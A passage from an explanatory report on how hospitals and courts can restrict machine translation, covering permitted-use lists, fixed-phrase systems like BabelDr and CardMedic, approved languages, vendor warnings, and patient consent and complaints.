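| National Center for State Courts, in Spulak | Directions, referrals, preliminary information | Drafts of documents, which a legal translator reviews | Courtroom talk, legal rights and process, extended or nuanced conversations (bilingual staff may help outside the courtroom) |
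| Word360 on Wondaa (vendor), in Salivio | Check-ins, standard instructions, managing appointments | Staff can connect to an interpreter | Sensitive or high-risk consultations |
| LanguageLine (vendor) | Scheduling, order confirmations, basic customer service | Insurance benefits, billing problems | Medical emergencies, legal consultations, mental health crises, child protection |
| Opalite (vendor), in Haynes | Routine reminders, educational content | Non-urgent clinical discussions, and complex or sensitive ones | None stated |
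| No Barrier (vendor), in Haynes | No separate category stated | "Complex clinical care", with escalation to an interpreter | None stated |
| Framework proposed by Haynes | Scheduling, directions, non-urgent portal messages, public education | Discharge instructions, preparation for tests, routine follow-up | Informed consent, end-of-life talks, behavioural health, acute emergencies, complex diagnoses |

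Spulak's court guide is the strictest about where machine translation may be used. Spulak tells courts never to use the technology in the courtroom and to prefer bilingual staff or qualified interpreters elsewhere whenever possible. The permitted uses also have conditions. For example, staff may use the software to help refer someone to a legal aid office, but it must not be the only way to get a referral. If staff use it to connect someone to another court service, that service must provide an interpreter.

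In the guide, Spulak reserves conversations about "an individual's situation" for interpreters and bilingual staff, but allows software to gather preliminary information about a person's situation. The difference is what the court does with the answer. A clerk may use the software to learn that a woman has come about an eviction and needs a Somali interpreter, but shouldn't use it to find out what the landlord did and then tell her which form to file. This distinction is workable, but the clerk must stop using the software when the woman starts to explain what happened.

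Spulak wants each court's policy to state which languages staff may use machine translation for, in which settings, and whether they must first try to find a person to interpret. The policy should also give criteria for recognising when a simple interaction has become complex. Courts had little experience to draw on when Spulak's guide appeared. Only one of the 11 states that answered a National Center survey used machine translation in any form, and that was for captions in English.

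The uses vendors propose for their software seem to follow their business models. Word360 and LanguageLine already sell human interpreting, so limiting the software to a narrow set of uses protects their main business as well as patients. Opalite and No Barrier, which Haynes groups with start-ups that lack large interpreter networks, describe much wider uses. Neither position is evidence of what the software can safely do, so a hospital should ask any vendor for test results in the conversations and languages the hospital has in mind.

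Opalite also uses its tiers differently from LanguageLine, whose highest level is for conversations that software should not handle alone. Opalite allows its system to be used in all three tiers and uses the tiers to decide how much human checking to add. The company told Haynes that it automatically flags medium- and high-risk content for review by the customer's staff or by certified interpreters, who can correct translations as they happen.

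Human review probably wouldn't save much in a long clinical conversation. A reviewer who can correct every sentence in time has to know both languages and follow the whole exchange, which is most of an interpreter's job. If the reviewer looks only at flagged sentences, the patient's safety depends on how reliably errors are flagged. A US hospital would also have to check that any staff it used as reviewers met the legal standard for that role.

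Haynes's framework would let software alone handle portal messages about "nonurgent issues". But a nurse can't tell whether a message in Tagalog is urgent until she has read the translation, and a bad translation could make an urgent message look routine.

### What users of interpreting think

CSA Research, a firm that studies the language industry, surveyed people about automated interpreting in late 2023 and early 2024. Among 243 end users, 54% considered it mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations and 16% for high-risk ones (SAFE-AI Task Force, *Update*, 2024). The end users included both frontline professionals and the people they served (Pielmeier, *Automated Interpreting*, CSA Research, 2024).

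End users were also less likely to think the software suitable for technical conversations (20%) than for non-technical ones (45%). The difference was smaller for urgency, with 26% thinking it suitable for urgent conversations and 40% for non-urgent ones. The 26% is notable because emergencies are often the first justification people give for using an app. However, the question didn't say whether an interpreter would be available, and the answers might well depend on that.

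CSA asked people who request or provide interpreting about specific uses for automated interpreting. The most favoured were notifications (60%), scheduling (57%) and balance enquiries (45%), which mostly involve short messages, dates and numbers. Asked which criteria matter most in deciding whether to use automated interpreting, 82% chose the accuracy required and 76% the risk of harm, but only 31% chose the time of need. Someone writing a list for a hospital that is open all night should probably give the time of need more weight.

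These are opinions, and only 11% of the 2,543 respondents had used or tested automated interpreting more than slightly. The systems have also improved since the survey. Interpreters, whose jobs are at stake, made up 67% of respondents, but the 54% and 16% figures come from end users alone. The results are still a reason to offer a choice even at the information desk, because 46% of end users did not rate the software as mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations.

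### When simple talk turns serious

A list classifies conversations before they begin, but people may stray from the subject once they start talking. Spulak warns courts that an interaction may start as low-risk and become high-risk, and that staff need training to recognise the change.

LanguageLine gives an example of how easily staff could miss a warning sign. A caller mentions in Spanish that their father has eaten little that day and seems a bit tired. The software translates the words accurately, and the care team hears nothing alarming. LanguageLine suggests that a human interpreter might notice a change of tone, or a phrase with a particular cultural meaning, that hints that the father is confused or nearly unresponsive. By conveying the caller's hesitation or urgency, the interpreter could prompt the clinician to ask more questions.

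The call is hypothetical, and LanguageLine sells the interpreting services that the example favors. A good nurse might also ask more questions after hearing the literal translation. But better translation won't fully solve the problem, because even a perfect transcript leaves out a warning that is in the caller's voice. The safest rule is to stop using machine translation at the first mention of anyone's health, however mild it sounds.

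Restricting the software to administrative staff wouldn't solve the problem either. A care coordinator who responded to Vieira's survey used machine translation both to confirm appointments and to understand medical complaints. While waiting at a Bristol medical practice in 2024, Vieira overheard receptionists give test results to two patients, one diabetic and the other pre-diabetic. Both had questions that the receptionists couldn't answer. Neither conversation involved translation, but a list of permitted uses that included "reception" would have covered both.

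The change can also come after a properly interpreted appointment. A paediatrician told Vieira that parents came back with follow-up questions once the telephone interpreter had gone. They typed the questions into Google Translate, and the doctor answered with yes, no or a number. Getting an interpreter back took about five minutes, which is hard to justify for a one-word answer. But the question could be a medically important one, such as whether to stop antibiotics.

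Some invented numbers show why this matters even if it happens rarely. Suppose a hospital desk uses the software for 60 conversations a day and one in 20 turns to someone's health. That makes three a day. If clerks recognise four out of five and stop, they still miss

60 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6 a day, or about four a week.

Most of those four conversations would probably cause no harm. But the hospital approved the software on the understanding that clerks would use it only for low-risk talk, so nobody would have planned for these conversations.

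### Whether narrow lists leave people with nothing

Critics of narrow lists can point to people who get no help at all. Emerson (2026) argues in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation* that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Word360's co-founder, Kavita Parmar, told Salivio that the company built Wondaa for "the conversations that don't happen, but should". Vieira is much more cautious about the technology but rejects the assumption that avoiding machine translation is always safer than using it.

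In the CSA survey, 44% of respondents agreed that a machine is better than no interpreter. The task force's later slides put the figure at "only 8%", but that counts only people who agreed strongly and leaves out the other 36% who agreed.

The objection is right that refusing to use machine translation can harm patients when no interpreter covers their language. Staff may also ignore a list that leaves them with no way to communicate, and use their own phones. But Emerson's argument about emergency departments doesn't carry over to other places. The alternative to software is often worst in emergency departments, so software could be worth using there and still be the wrong choice in a clinic that had three weeks to book an interpreter. "Working in an emergency department" could also mean anything from asking for a patient's address to explaining a stroke treatment.

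A better approach is to keep the list of routine uses narrow and write a separate rule for when no interpreter can be found. Contra Costa Health takes a similar approach. The county requires a human to be involved in all direct communication with patients, but in emergencies it gives clinicians limited discretion to use machine translation, for example to share lab results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. Because the exception is limited to emergencies, it doesn't make translating treatment instructions a routine use of the software.

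Such an exception can easily become routine, particularly if the software is cheaper than an interpreter. The rule should limit the software to what can't wait. It should also keep the conditions HHS attaches to emergencies, which are that staff keep looking for an interpreter and a qualified translator checks the text afterwards.

### A list for a hospital registration desk

Suppose a hospital wants to use live speech translation at its main registration desk. It has telephone interpreters for most languages during the day but patchy cover at night. The Scripps policy, though written for human helpers, is a useful starting point. It lets bilingual staff, relatives and friends help with "general information", such as directions, demographic details, social conversation and comfort. It requires a qualified interpreter for critical medical communication, which includes diagnoses, consent, medication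 education, discharge instructions and patient complaints.

The software's list should be shorter than the one for human helpers, because a bilingual colleague chatting with a patient about the weather can notice that the patient is short of breath and say so. "Comfort" is also risky at this desk, because "I'm cold" could be a request for a blanket or a symptom of infection. The hospital might write the following:

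Users and languages: trained registration clerks may use the hospital's contracted app, at this desk only, in languages the hospital has tested and approved.

Permitted uses:

- finding out which language the patient speaks, and saying that a free interpreter is available or on the way;
- giving directions to departments, lifts and toilets;
- confirming the patient's name, date of birth, address and telephone number, which the patient then checks on paper or on screen;
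- confirming the time and place of an existing appointment, with a printed slip that gives both in figures;
- telling the patient where to wait and roughly how long.

Exclusions:

- the reason for the visit, symptoms, allergies, medicines and pregnancy;
- test results;
- instructions for preparing for a test or operation, including when to stop eating and drinking;
- consent and privacy forms, and any decision to refuse care or an interpreter;
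- insurance cover, bills and help with costs;
- complaints, and questions about whether the patient is safe at home.

Stop conditions. The clerk stops using the app and calls an interpreter if:

- the patient or a companion mentions anyone's health, even in passing;
- the patient asks whether they may eat, drink, take something or go home;
- an answer doesn't fit the question, or the clerk has to ask the same thing a third time;
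- the patient seems distressed or confused, or a companion keeps answering for them;
- the patient asks for a person.

If the patient looks ill or mentions a symptom, the clerk also calls a nurse at once and doesn't wait for the interpreter.

Some of these choices are debatable. A wrong date of birth could attach the visit to another patient's record, but the patient can catch the error by reading the digits. A patient who can't read needs an interpreter for that step. LanguageLine would let software handle billing problems with an interpreter ready to step in, but this hospital excludes them because a patient who misunderstands the price may leave without being seen. Asking about allergies would take only a moment, but neither the clerk nor the patient could easily tell if the app had named the wrong drug.

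The stop conditions will sometimes interrupt a harmless conversation. For example, a man checks in, confirms his address and asks where he can get a coffee. His question is usually harmless, but if he is about to have an operation under general anaesthetic, the clerk could put him at risk by directing him to the café. A question about drinking is on the list of reasons to stop, so she calls an interpreter and asks a nurse whether he is supposed to be fasting.

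At night, the same clerk may find that no interpreter is available for the patient's language. The hospital's exception would let her use the app to ask what is wrong and tell the patient that help is coming, while a colleague keeps trying the telephone interpreting companies. She tells the nurse what the patient said and that the app translated it, so the nurse knows to look for other signs before relying on it.

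## Restricting what the system can say and in which languages

Developers can build limits into translation software so that staff have fewer rules to remember about what they may use it for. The most restrictive design is a fixed-phrase system, which can output only stored sentences that professionals have already translated. A nurse can use one to ask "Do you have a fever?" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, but she can't ask whether the patient's flat is heated unless someone foresaw that question and had it translated.

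In older fixed-phrase apps, staff search for each sentence through menus or keywords, which is slow when a patient is in pain. The University of Geneva and Geneva University Hospitals developed BabelDr so that doctors could speak instead of searching.

### How BabelDr works

By 2021 BabelDr translated from French into Albanian, Arabic, Dari, Farsi, Spanish, Tigrinya and Swiss French sign language. Bouillon, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *A Speech-enabled Fixed-phrase Translator for Healthcare Accessibility*, describe how a question reaches the patient:

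1. The doctor selects the patient's language and sex, and the main complaint, such as abdominal pain.
2. The doctor asks a question aloud. One speech recognition program knows only wordings that the developers wrote out in advance, and BabelDr uses its result if the confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it uses a second program with a much larger vocabulary.
3. The software finds the stored sentence closest in meaning.
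4. The screen shows that sentence in French, and the patient hears nothing until the doctor approves it.
5. The software displays and speaks the professional translation, or plays a video in sign language.
6. The patient nods, points or taps a picture.

BabelDr matches many wordings to the same stored sentence. For example, it matches "Is your temperature high?" to "Do you have fever?" (Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019, *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings*). The doctor's approval matters because a match can change the meaning. The developers call this approval step "backtranslation", but it is more dependable than translating machine output back, which can introduce new errors, because the BabelDr user reads the same sentence that the translator worked from.

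The 2021 version of BabelDr had 10,991 stored sentences, which the developers generated from 2,629 patterns with slots for details such as the type of pain. Slots save translators a lot of work, but they are safe only where one word can replace another without changing the rest of the translation. *Helping Domain Experts Build Speech Translation Systems* (2015), which describes a forerunner of BabelDr, treats finding such words as a central design problem.

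When Bouillon and colleagues tested BabelDr on recorded questions from doctors, the few choices on screen left out the right sentence 5% of the time. A doctor who reads the screen should reject the wrong choices and try again, so most of these failures cause delays, but a doctor in a hurry might approve a sentence that is nearly right.

### Comparisons with Google Translate

In the first comparison, at the Geneva hospitals, five doctors and four medical students tried to diagnose two Arabic speakers who were acting out appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation (Bouillon, Gerlach and colleagues, 2017, *BabelDr vs Google Translate*). Each participant used BabelDr for one patient and Google Translate for the other. They reached the correct diagnosis in eight of nine interviews with BabelDr and five of nine with Google Translate. Most of the difference came from the students, who got three of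 four right with BabelDr and one of four with Google Translate, perhaps because BabelDr's list of questions reminded them what to ask.

Three translation students then rated the Arabic versions of the doctors' questions. By majority vote, 93% of BabelDr's were correct, against 38% of Google's. But those percentages leave out everything the doctors tried to say and couldn't. The doctors made 156 attempts with BabelDr, of which 109 reached the patient and 101 were correct. With Google, they made 150 attempts, of which 140 reached the patient and 53 were correct. As a share of all attempts, that gives

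BabelDr: 101 / 156 = 65%

Google Translate: 53 / 150 = 35%.

BabelDr still did better, by a smaller margin. Its failures were also easier to deal with, because the doctor could see that a question hadn't gone through and rephrase it, while the patient heard most of Google's bad translations. About two-thirds of BabelDr's failures came from sentences outside its range, including "What is your problem?" and "I will call the nurse."

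Google's software has changed so much since 2017 that its scores are now mainly of historical interest. A later study by Spechbach and colleagues tested BabelDr alone. Twelve doctors each interviewed two actors, one with a bladder infection and one with renal colic, the pain a kidney stone causes. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in all 24 interviews, in a median time of about 14 minutes for the infection and 17 for the colic. They knew beforehand that the complaint was lower back pain. Half of them felt constrained by the tool, and their skill with it varied widely. In the colic interviews, one doctor got only 13 of 35 spoken questions through to the patient, while another got all 20 through.

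The most recent of these comparisons found a much narrower gap. In *BabelDr vs. Google Translate*, a master's thesis by Mali (2023), seven pharmacists and a pharmacy assistant questioned Arabic speakers acting out a bladder infection, a headache or a sore throat. All 16 sessions, eight with each tool, ended in a correct diagnosis. Two bilingual pharmacists rated 83% and 85% of BabelDr's translations correct, and each rated 79% of Google's correct. Neither found a dangerous translation from either tool.

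Mali asked three translation students to judge the Arabic as if they were patients who knew little of the standard language, and they were more worried. Together they marked translations as dangerous four times across BabelDr's 65 sentences and 16 times across Google's 96. Their agreement was poor, so these counts are only a rough guide.

Mali also found that a stored translation can be wrong. BabelDr's library paired "Do you have a chronic disease?" with an Arabic question about an acute illness. The doctor can't catch a mistake like that when approving the sentence, because the French on the screen is correct. Every Arabic-speaking patient hears the wrong question until someone who reads both languages corrects the stored translation.

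All three studies were small. BabelDr's developers ran the first two, and one of them supervised Mali's thesis.

### The patient's side of the conversation

Developers can prepare a clinician's questions because medical interviews follow familiar patterns, but they can't prepare the patient's answers in the same way. BabelDr therefore originally allowed only questions that a patient could answer with yes, no or a gesture. Mali's pharmacists pointed out that they are trained to start with open questions instead.

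An open question can bring out something the clinician would not have thought to ask about. Suppose a man has been taking his brother's tablets for back pain, and they are making his stomach bleed. If the doctor asks only closed questions about fever, urine and kidney pain, the man can answer them all truthfully but has no way to mention the tablets.

The Geneva studies could hardly have detected this problem. In the 2017 and 2019 studies, the researchers gave the actors a list of symptoms and told them to answer questions about anything else with "no" or a noncommittal reply, so none of them had an unexpected fact to volunteer. The 24 correct diagnoses show that doctors can confirm a common illness through closed questions, which is easier than discovering an uncommon one.

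BabelDr's developers considered letting patients speak or type but chose pictures instead. Many of the languages had no speech recognition software, typing would exclude people who can't read, and someone arriving at an emergency department has no time to learn which phrases a system knows. Each stored question has its own set of pictured answers, such as different kinds of pain, and the patient taps one. According to Bouillon and colleagues, all the patients in one evaluation preferred the version with pictures because they could explain their symptoms more efficiently.

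Patients also can't always answer by pointing or choosing a picture. In the bladder infection sessions in Mali, women playing the patient were reluctant to point to their genitals, and BabelDr had no picture of them to tap, so the pharmacists repeatedly asked where the pain was. The developers could add that picture, but they would also have to anticipate every other missing answer.

### Phrase libraries in British hospitals

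CardMedic, a British product that dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, is a library of scripts for common clinical conversations. Staff choose a topic and show or play the script in the patient's language, in sign language or in simplified English. More than 25 NHS trusts use it, and it covers over 50 languages, according to *CardMedic* (August 2026), a page from SBRI Healthcare, an NHS innovation programme. Staff can download content in advance and use it offline.

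Scripts suit short, predictable exchanges in which staff do most of the talking. The chief nurse at Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust gave taking blood as an example in Practice Business' *Healthcare App Enhances Patient Care*. A patient having blood taken mainly needs to know what will happen and when to keep still. The chief nurse said the trust uses interpreters for ward rounds and scheduled appointments.

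CardMedic no longer limits users to its scripts. It advertises a speech-to-text translation tool that lets conversations "expand beyond the scripts", and Hillingdon's hospitals describe the tool as "ad-hoc machine translation" in *Additional translation tool supports better patient care*. A nurse can therefore start with a professionally checked script and, when the patient asks a question, switch to unchecked machine translation in the same app. The app also connects staff to interpreters, who would often be the better choice at that point. LanguageLine, which has a commercial interest because it supplies interpreters through CardMedic, rightly says that static scripts "could only go so far" in complex or emotional conversations.

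Wondaa, which its maker offers for routine exchanges, similarly combines phrase packs for settings such as maternity and emergency care with open voice translation in more than 100 languages. Salivio reports that clinical linguists and health professionals developed the phrases. A hospital should ask whether professionals also translated each phrase into each language. If the app sends a well-written English phrase through an ordinary translation engine, only the English wording is set in advance.

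An evaluation of CardMedic in urgent care in Sussex covered about 7,500 patient interactions. All the staff surveyed said it improved communication, and 96% said it was faster than what they had used before. Their answers are good evidence that CardMedic is convenient but weak evidence that it is accurate, because staff who don't speak the patient's language can't judge accuracy. SBRI Healthcare quotes one patient who felt "able to give proper consent", but most of the lists in the previous section reserve consent conversations for interpreters, and even a script that explains an operation accurately can leave the patient unable to ask questions about it.

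### Limiting the languages

An institution can also restrict open translation by language. Software can enforce the kind of language list Spulak recommends for courts by showing only approved languages in the menu. It should also prevent automatic language detection from switching to an unapproved language, because a clerk might not notice the switch.

A list of approved languages is needed because translation quality varies widely. In a study of emergency department instructions that Spulak cites, Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Quality can also vary between dialects of the same language. The students in Mali's study judged 85% of BabelDr's Arabic sentences correct for a Lebanese speaker but 62% for a Tunisian. Only one student judged each dialect, so the figures are rough, but a hospital that sees many Tunisian patients would be unwise to approve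 "Arabic" after testing it only with a Lebanese speaker. Spulak notes that one Microsoft speech recognition page listed only two varieties of Spanish in 2025, those of Spain and Mexico.

Each approval should cover speech in both directions as well as translation. Tigrinya had no publicly available synthetic voice, so the BabelDr team hired a speaker to record the sentences and built a voice from her recordings. When they tried the voice on 2,150 prompts, 573 sounded poor enough that she had to record them herself.

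If the list of approved languages is short, a clerk may pick a similar language for someone whose own isn't listed, such as Farsi for a Dari speaker. It would be safer for the menu to show the unapproved languages too, with a button beside each that calls an interpreter.

### Glossaries and adapted engines

General translation software can mistranslate terms in specialised settings, as it did in the court pilot where it kept translating "court" as a sports court. The National Center for State Courts did not name the court or the language, but Spanish, for example, uses *tribunal* for a court of law and *cancha* for a tennis court. A general engine has to choose between them from context, and "The court is on the second floor" provides very little. Because the software made the mistake routinely, a bilingual person who read a page or two of output before the launch would probably have spotted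 it.

A glossary is a list of terms with the translations the software should use. It works well for this kind of error because "court" nearly always means a court of law when people say it in a courthouse. But a glossary that replaces every instance would mistranslate the word when a witness says the fight started on the basketball court.

Adding a term to a glossary doesn't guarantee that the software will use it, particularly in speech. *PHRASED* (2025) tested a way of giving speech translation models a dictionary of phrases. The dictionary helped, but one large model still produced the correct phrase only about 55% of the time. One sample error, from a weaker method, changed giving a company "the marketing and distribution of the movie" to giving it the movie.

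Developers can go further and adapt the whole engine to one field by training it on good translations from that field. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, did this for its Court Application for Translation. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court customised Microsoft's Azure translator, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages its users most needed. It hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output, tracked errors so it could correct them, and put disclaimers on translated documents. The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* credits the combination of software and human review with better accuracy, lower costs and faster case processing.

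Orange County uses the tool for information and documents, so a reviewer has time to correct a draft. If a court used the same engine in a live conversation, the engine would still have its legal vocabulary, but a reviewer wouldn't have time to correct its output. The American Translators Association, which Spulak quotes, considers custom engines much more reliable on terminology but says their output still needs human review.

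Fixed phrases can also be used to adapt an engine. In *Factors Affecting Translation Quality in In-context Learning for Multilingual Medical Domain*, Mutal, Rubino and Bouillon (2025) had a small general language model translate sentences from medical dialogues, using material from the BabelDr project. They measured the output with ChrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its characters match a reference translation. The model averaged 20 without examples and 48 when its instructions included one similar sentence and its stored translation. The gains levelled off after four or five examples.

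Part of that jump may come from matching the style of BabelDr's translators. They were allowed to rephrase freely for patients, so an accurate but literal translation would have scored badly until the model was given an example of their style. Scores rose much less on public health articles, from about 45 to 53.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Fixed phrases | Adapted engine | Open translation |
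|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Prepared questions, instructions and answers | Any sentence, but best within its field | Any sentence on any subject |
| Typical errors | No match, a wrong match that the user approves, or a stored mistranslation that repeats | Correct terms in a sentence with the wrong meaning; field-specific meanings used outside the field | Wrong sense of a word, or a fluent sentence with a changed meaning |
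| Upkeep | Translators, and sometimes voice recordings, for each new phrase and language | New terms and examples, with retesting after each change | Mostly the vendor's job, but the institution has to retest after updates |
| Ease of testing | Professionals can check every stored translation | Testers can check listed terms fully and other sentences by sampling | Testers can only sample |

Fixed phrases have their clearest advantage in testing. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of BabelDr's 10,991 sentences, checking a language would take about 183 hours, or less than five working weeks. No amount of time would be enough to check everything an open system might say. Suppose testers read 300 randomly chosen translations and find no critical error. The true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a clean sample would turn up by luck about one time in 20:

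0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A developer may also update an open system the following week, and the sample would then describe software that no longer exists.

Checking in advance also has a legal benefit in the United States. A stored sentence written by a qualified human translator should fall outside the federal health rule's definition of machine translation, though the duty to offer an interpreter still applies.

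The main drawback of this control is upkeep. CardMedic can write scripts for a particular customer, but according to its entry in a government purchasing catalogue, customers can't edit the library themselves. A hospital that changes its fasting instructions has to wait for the company to update the script. Adding languages also takes work. When Stockport NHS Foundation Trust introduced CardMedic, the company was still adding Kurdish Sorani, one of the five most common non-English languages in the area.

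### Whether stronger models have weakened the case for fixed phrases

Fixed phrases have lost much of their accuracy advantage over general models, at least in widely used languages. BabelDr's lead over Google Translate was 55 percentage points in 2017 and about five in 2023, although the raters and the illnesses differed. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on translating 22 medical documents into eight languages. All four scored above 0.92 on an automatic measure of how well the meaning was preserved, where 1 is a perfect match. The difference between languages with plentiful and scarce training data was not statistically significant.

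*Evaluating Large Language Models for Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation* (Mutal, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the BabelDr project, was less favourable. It found that general models showed promise but fell short on medical dialogue in languages with little training data, where engines built for the medical field were more reliable. Mutal tested the short questions and instructions of a consultation, in languages including Tigrinya, Dari and Tunisian Arabic, while Anyaegbuna's study tested written documents, and its low-data languages were Tagalog and Haitian Creole. Mutal also had experts judge the translations, whereas Anyaegbuna used a similarity score, which can stay high even when a translation loses a "not".

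Accuracy alone is now a weak reason to restrict a nurse to stored phrases with a Spanish-speaking patient. The case for stored phrases remains stronger for Tigrinya, and for instructions that staff repeat word for word every day. A hospital that tells hundreds of patients a month when to stop eating before surgery gains nothing from having software retranslate the instruction each time.

Stronger models can also improve fixed-phrase systems. BabelDr already uses a neural network to match speech to stored sentences, and a more capable model should recognise more of the ways doctors phrase a question. It could also draft translations of new phrases for professionals to correct. In both cases the patient would still hear only sentences a person had approved.

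Open translation is most useful for the patient's answers, because a phrase library handles them poorly. A hospital could use stored questions for the doctor and open translation for the replies. If a reply were translated as "discomfort in the chest", the doctor could follow it with a stored question about whether it feels like something pressing, and the patient could nod. Such follow-up questions would catch some errors in the translated replies, but only when enough of the meaning came through for the doctor to know what to ask next.

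## Telling people about the limits and getting their consent

Translation software will make mistakes even when a hospital limits it to a few conversations and languages. Managers need to know this when they decide where to allow the software, and clerks need to know it while they are using it. Patients also need to know it, and to know what alternatives they have. Developers address their warnings to the people who buy or operate the software, so patients depend on the hospital to pass those warnings on.

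### What developers tell buyers

In a 2024 transparency note, Microsoft advises buyers of Translator Pro, a phone app that translates speech for organisations, to avoid using translation without human review where it could have a "consequential impact on life opportunities or legal status". If an error might affect someone's rights or their access to health care, housing or benefits, a qualified human should check the translation before anyone bases a decision on it.

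Taken literally, this advice rules out machine translation in most clinical conversations. A triage nurse who asks about chest pain decides within minutes how urgently the patient needs a doctor, before a reviewer can check the translation. Staff could still use machine translation to give directions to the X-ray department.

Microsoft also advises against using the app's voice features in public or open places, where the microphone might record people who haven't agreed to it. Hospital registration desks are usually in such places, so even a hospital with a sensible list of permitted uses for the desk might still have to move translated conversations into a side room.

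The note lists familiar causes of error, such as background noise, but gives no error rates. For test results, Microsoft refers readers to its notes on speech recognition and speech synthesis, but names no note for the translation step between them. Buyers who want to know how well the app translates Russian have to ask the company or test the app themselves.

Apple's warning about Live Translation, which plays translations through its AirPods earphones, is much shorter. In a footnote to *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*, Apple states that the output "may be inaccurate, unexpected or offensive" and tells users to check important information. The footnote doesn't rule out any subject or explain how someone who speaks only one of the languages could check it. A patient who hears the doctor's translated words from an iPhone speaker is also unlikely to have read the footnote.

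Microsoft is much more encouraging about Interpreter, an AI agent in its Teams video-calling software. On its help page, Microsoft calls it ideal for meetings where "you'd traditionally rely on a human interpreter", and suggests one of its two modes for customer interactions and negotiations. Further down, Microsoft warns that names, genders and technical terms may come out wrong, and that the translation can fall behind in rapid exchanges. The page doesn't advise keeping a human interpreter for medical or legal matters.

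The two pages don't strictly contradict each other, because Teams is mainly for office meetings, where a wrong name may only be embarrassing. But a clinic that already holds video appointments on Teams could turn on Interpreter without seeing the advice about Translator Pro. Buyers should look for a developer's strictest advice about any product that does the same job, and ask why it wouldn't apply to theirs.

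### What staff need to know

The managers who read these documents may not tell staff what is in them. In Translator Pro, an administrator decides whether the app saves the audio and transcript of each conversation, and employees can't see that setting. A clerk could tell a patient in good faith that the phone keeps no record, then find the conversation in the app's history. Before clerks use the app, they need to know what it saves and which conversations and languages the hospital allows.

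The way staff speak also affects the quality of the translation. For Teams, Microsoft recommends short sentences, frequent pauses and simpler technical language. Patients do much of the talking but haven't read this advice, so someone who describes three weeks of stomach pain in one long sentence may get a worse translation than the doctor does. A hospital could add a stored phrase that asks patients to say a little at a time.

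The software can also affect decisions by staff who never use it. In *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, a list of questions ratified by the US council on health care interpreting, Roat (2024) asks hospitals how they will document the software's use. If a nurse writes "no allergies" without adding that an app translated the answer, a surgeon who reads the note the next day has no reason to ask again.

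### What the patient is agreeing to

According to Spulak's summary of the SAFE-AI Task Force's June 2024 guidance on AI interpreting, people should be able to accept or decline the software "with confidence that a human translator will be provided in a timely manner". They should also be able to switch to a human at any time, opt in or out of data collection without penalty, and report errors or harm through a simple grievance process. The organisation should explain privacy in terms they can understand and tell them how much of the interpreting is done by AI.

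Asking patients to consent to machine translation gives them a real choice mainly when a human interpreter is available soon. If a clerk offers a translation app now or an interpreter in four hours, nearly everyone with a sick child will take the app, whether or not they trust it. The hospital should still ask, because a patient may prefer to wait or may have a bilingual sister on the way. But it shouldn't treat a high acceptance rate as evidence that patients like the software.

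Refusing the software can also put people at an unintended disadvantage. Suppose a man at a hospital asks for an interpreter and the clerk serves the next six people while he waits. He has lost his place in the queue for exercising his right, and the people behind him have seen that refusing means a longer wait. The hospital could prevent this by keeping his place.

When no interpreter is available, staff should say so and say that they are still looking, instead of reading out a notice that offers one. The patient can still refuse the app, but this is a much weaker choice than the one the task force describes. To justify using the software, the hospital has to point to the emergency and can't rely on the patient's agreement alone.

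Roat suggests giving patients and clinicians the choice every time the software is used. If the purpose of the conversation changes and the new purpose is on the permitted list, staff should ask again, because a patient who accepted the app for directions hasn't agreed to hear test results through it. A doctor who doesn't trust the app with a complicated medical history should be able to decline it, even if the patient is happy to use it.

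Agreeing to use the app is also different from agreeing to treatment. A patient who accepts machine translation may not have understood an operation, even after nodding at a translated description of it. Haynes reports that, according to HHS, AI cannot substitute for a human interpreter in situations involving consent, and the patient's permission to use the software doesn't change that.

### Data and complaints

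People should be asked separately whether they consent to machine translation and whether they consent to having the conversation stored. A woman may be glad of an app that lets her describe a miscarriage without a stranger in the room, but object strongly to the hospital keeping a recording of what she said. If her only options are to accept both or wait for an interpreter, she can't use the app without letting the hospital keep the recording.

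Opting out, like automatic deletion, makes mistakes harder to investigate. Spulak wants courts to decide in advance how they would get a transcript if someone complained about a live translation. This is a practical problem in Teams, where recordings contain only the original audio and translated transcripts are available only during the meeting.

Suppose a Spanish-speaking tenant complains that the software told her to come on Thursday. The clerk can be heard saying "Tuesday" in English on the recording, but there is no record of the Spanish she heard. It would look to anyone reviewing the complaint as though she had misheard.

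California already has a complaint system that could take such cases. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Ensuring Access* page, a court rule required every superior court to create a complaint form for language services by the end of 2018. Under the council's *Local LEP Plan Template* (2026), courts also report all these complaints to the council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The template covers problems such as missing interpreters and poor translations of local forms but doesn't mention machine translation, so a tenant might not realise that she could complain about a translation app.

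People can only report errors they notice. If the tenant arrives on Thursday and learns she has lost her case, she may well blame herself rather than the translation. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the software works, though those that do arrive are worth investigating carefully.

### Why a person should translate the notice

A warning that the app translates itself is least reliable in the languages where patients need it most. If the software drops the "not" from "This translation may not be correct", the patient hears a reassurance. The clerk has no way to notice the mistake and believes that she has warned him.

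Microsoft states at the top of its Translator Pro note that non-English translations are "for convenience only" and that the English version is binding. A company can protect itself this way, but a hospital can't reasonably tell a Vietnamese speaker to consult the English version of its notice.

The Judicial Council of California's *Translation Protocol* (2024) requires qualified translators to translate machine translation disclaimers into the user's main language. It also sets standards for English originals, including simple sentences, no idioms and, for instructional materials, a fifth-grade reading level (about age ten). These standards suit spoken notices too, since they make the text easier to translate and easier for listeners to understand.

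This precaution is cheap, because putting a 50-word English notice into 30 languages comes to only 1,500 words of translation, and the hospital can use the translations for years. It should also pay native speakers to record them, since some patients can't read and synthetic voices are poor in some languages. There should also be recordings in languages the software doesn't support, with a message that staff will find an interpreter.

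### California's disclaimer and a spoken alternative

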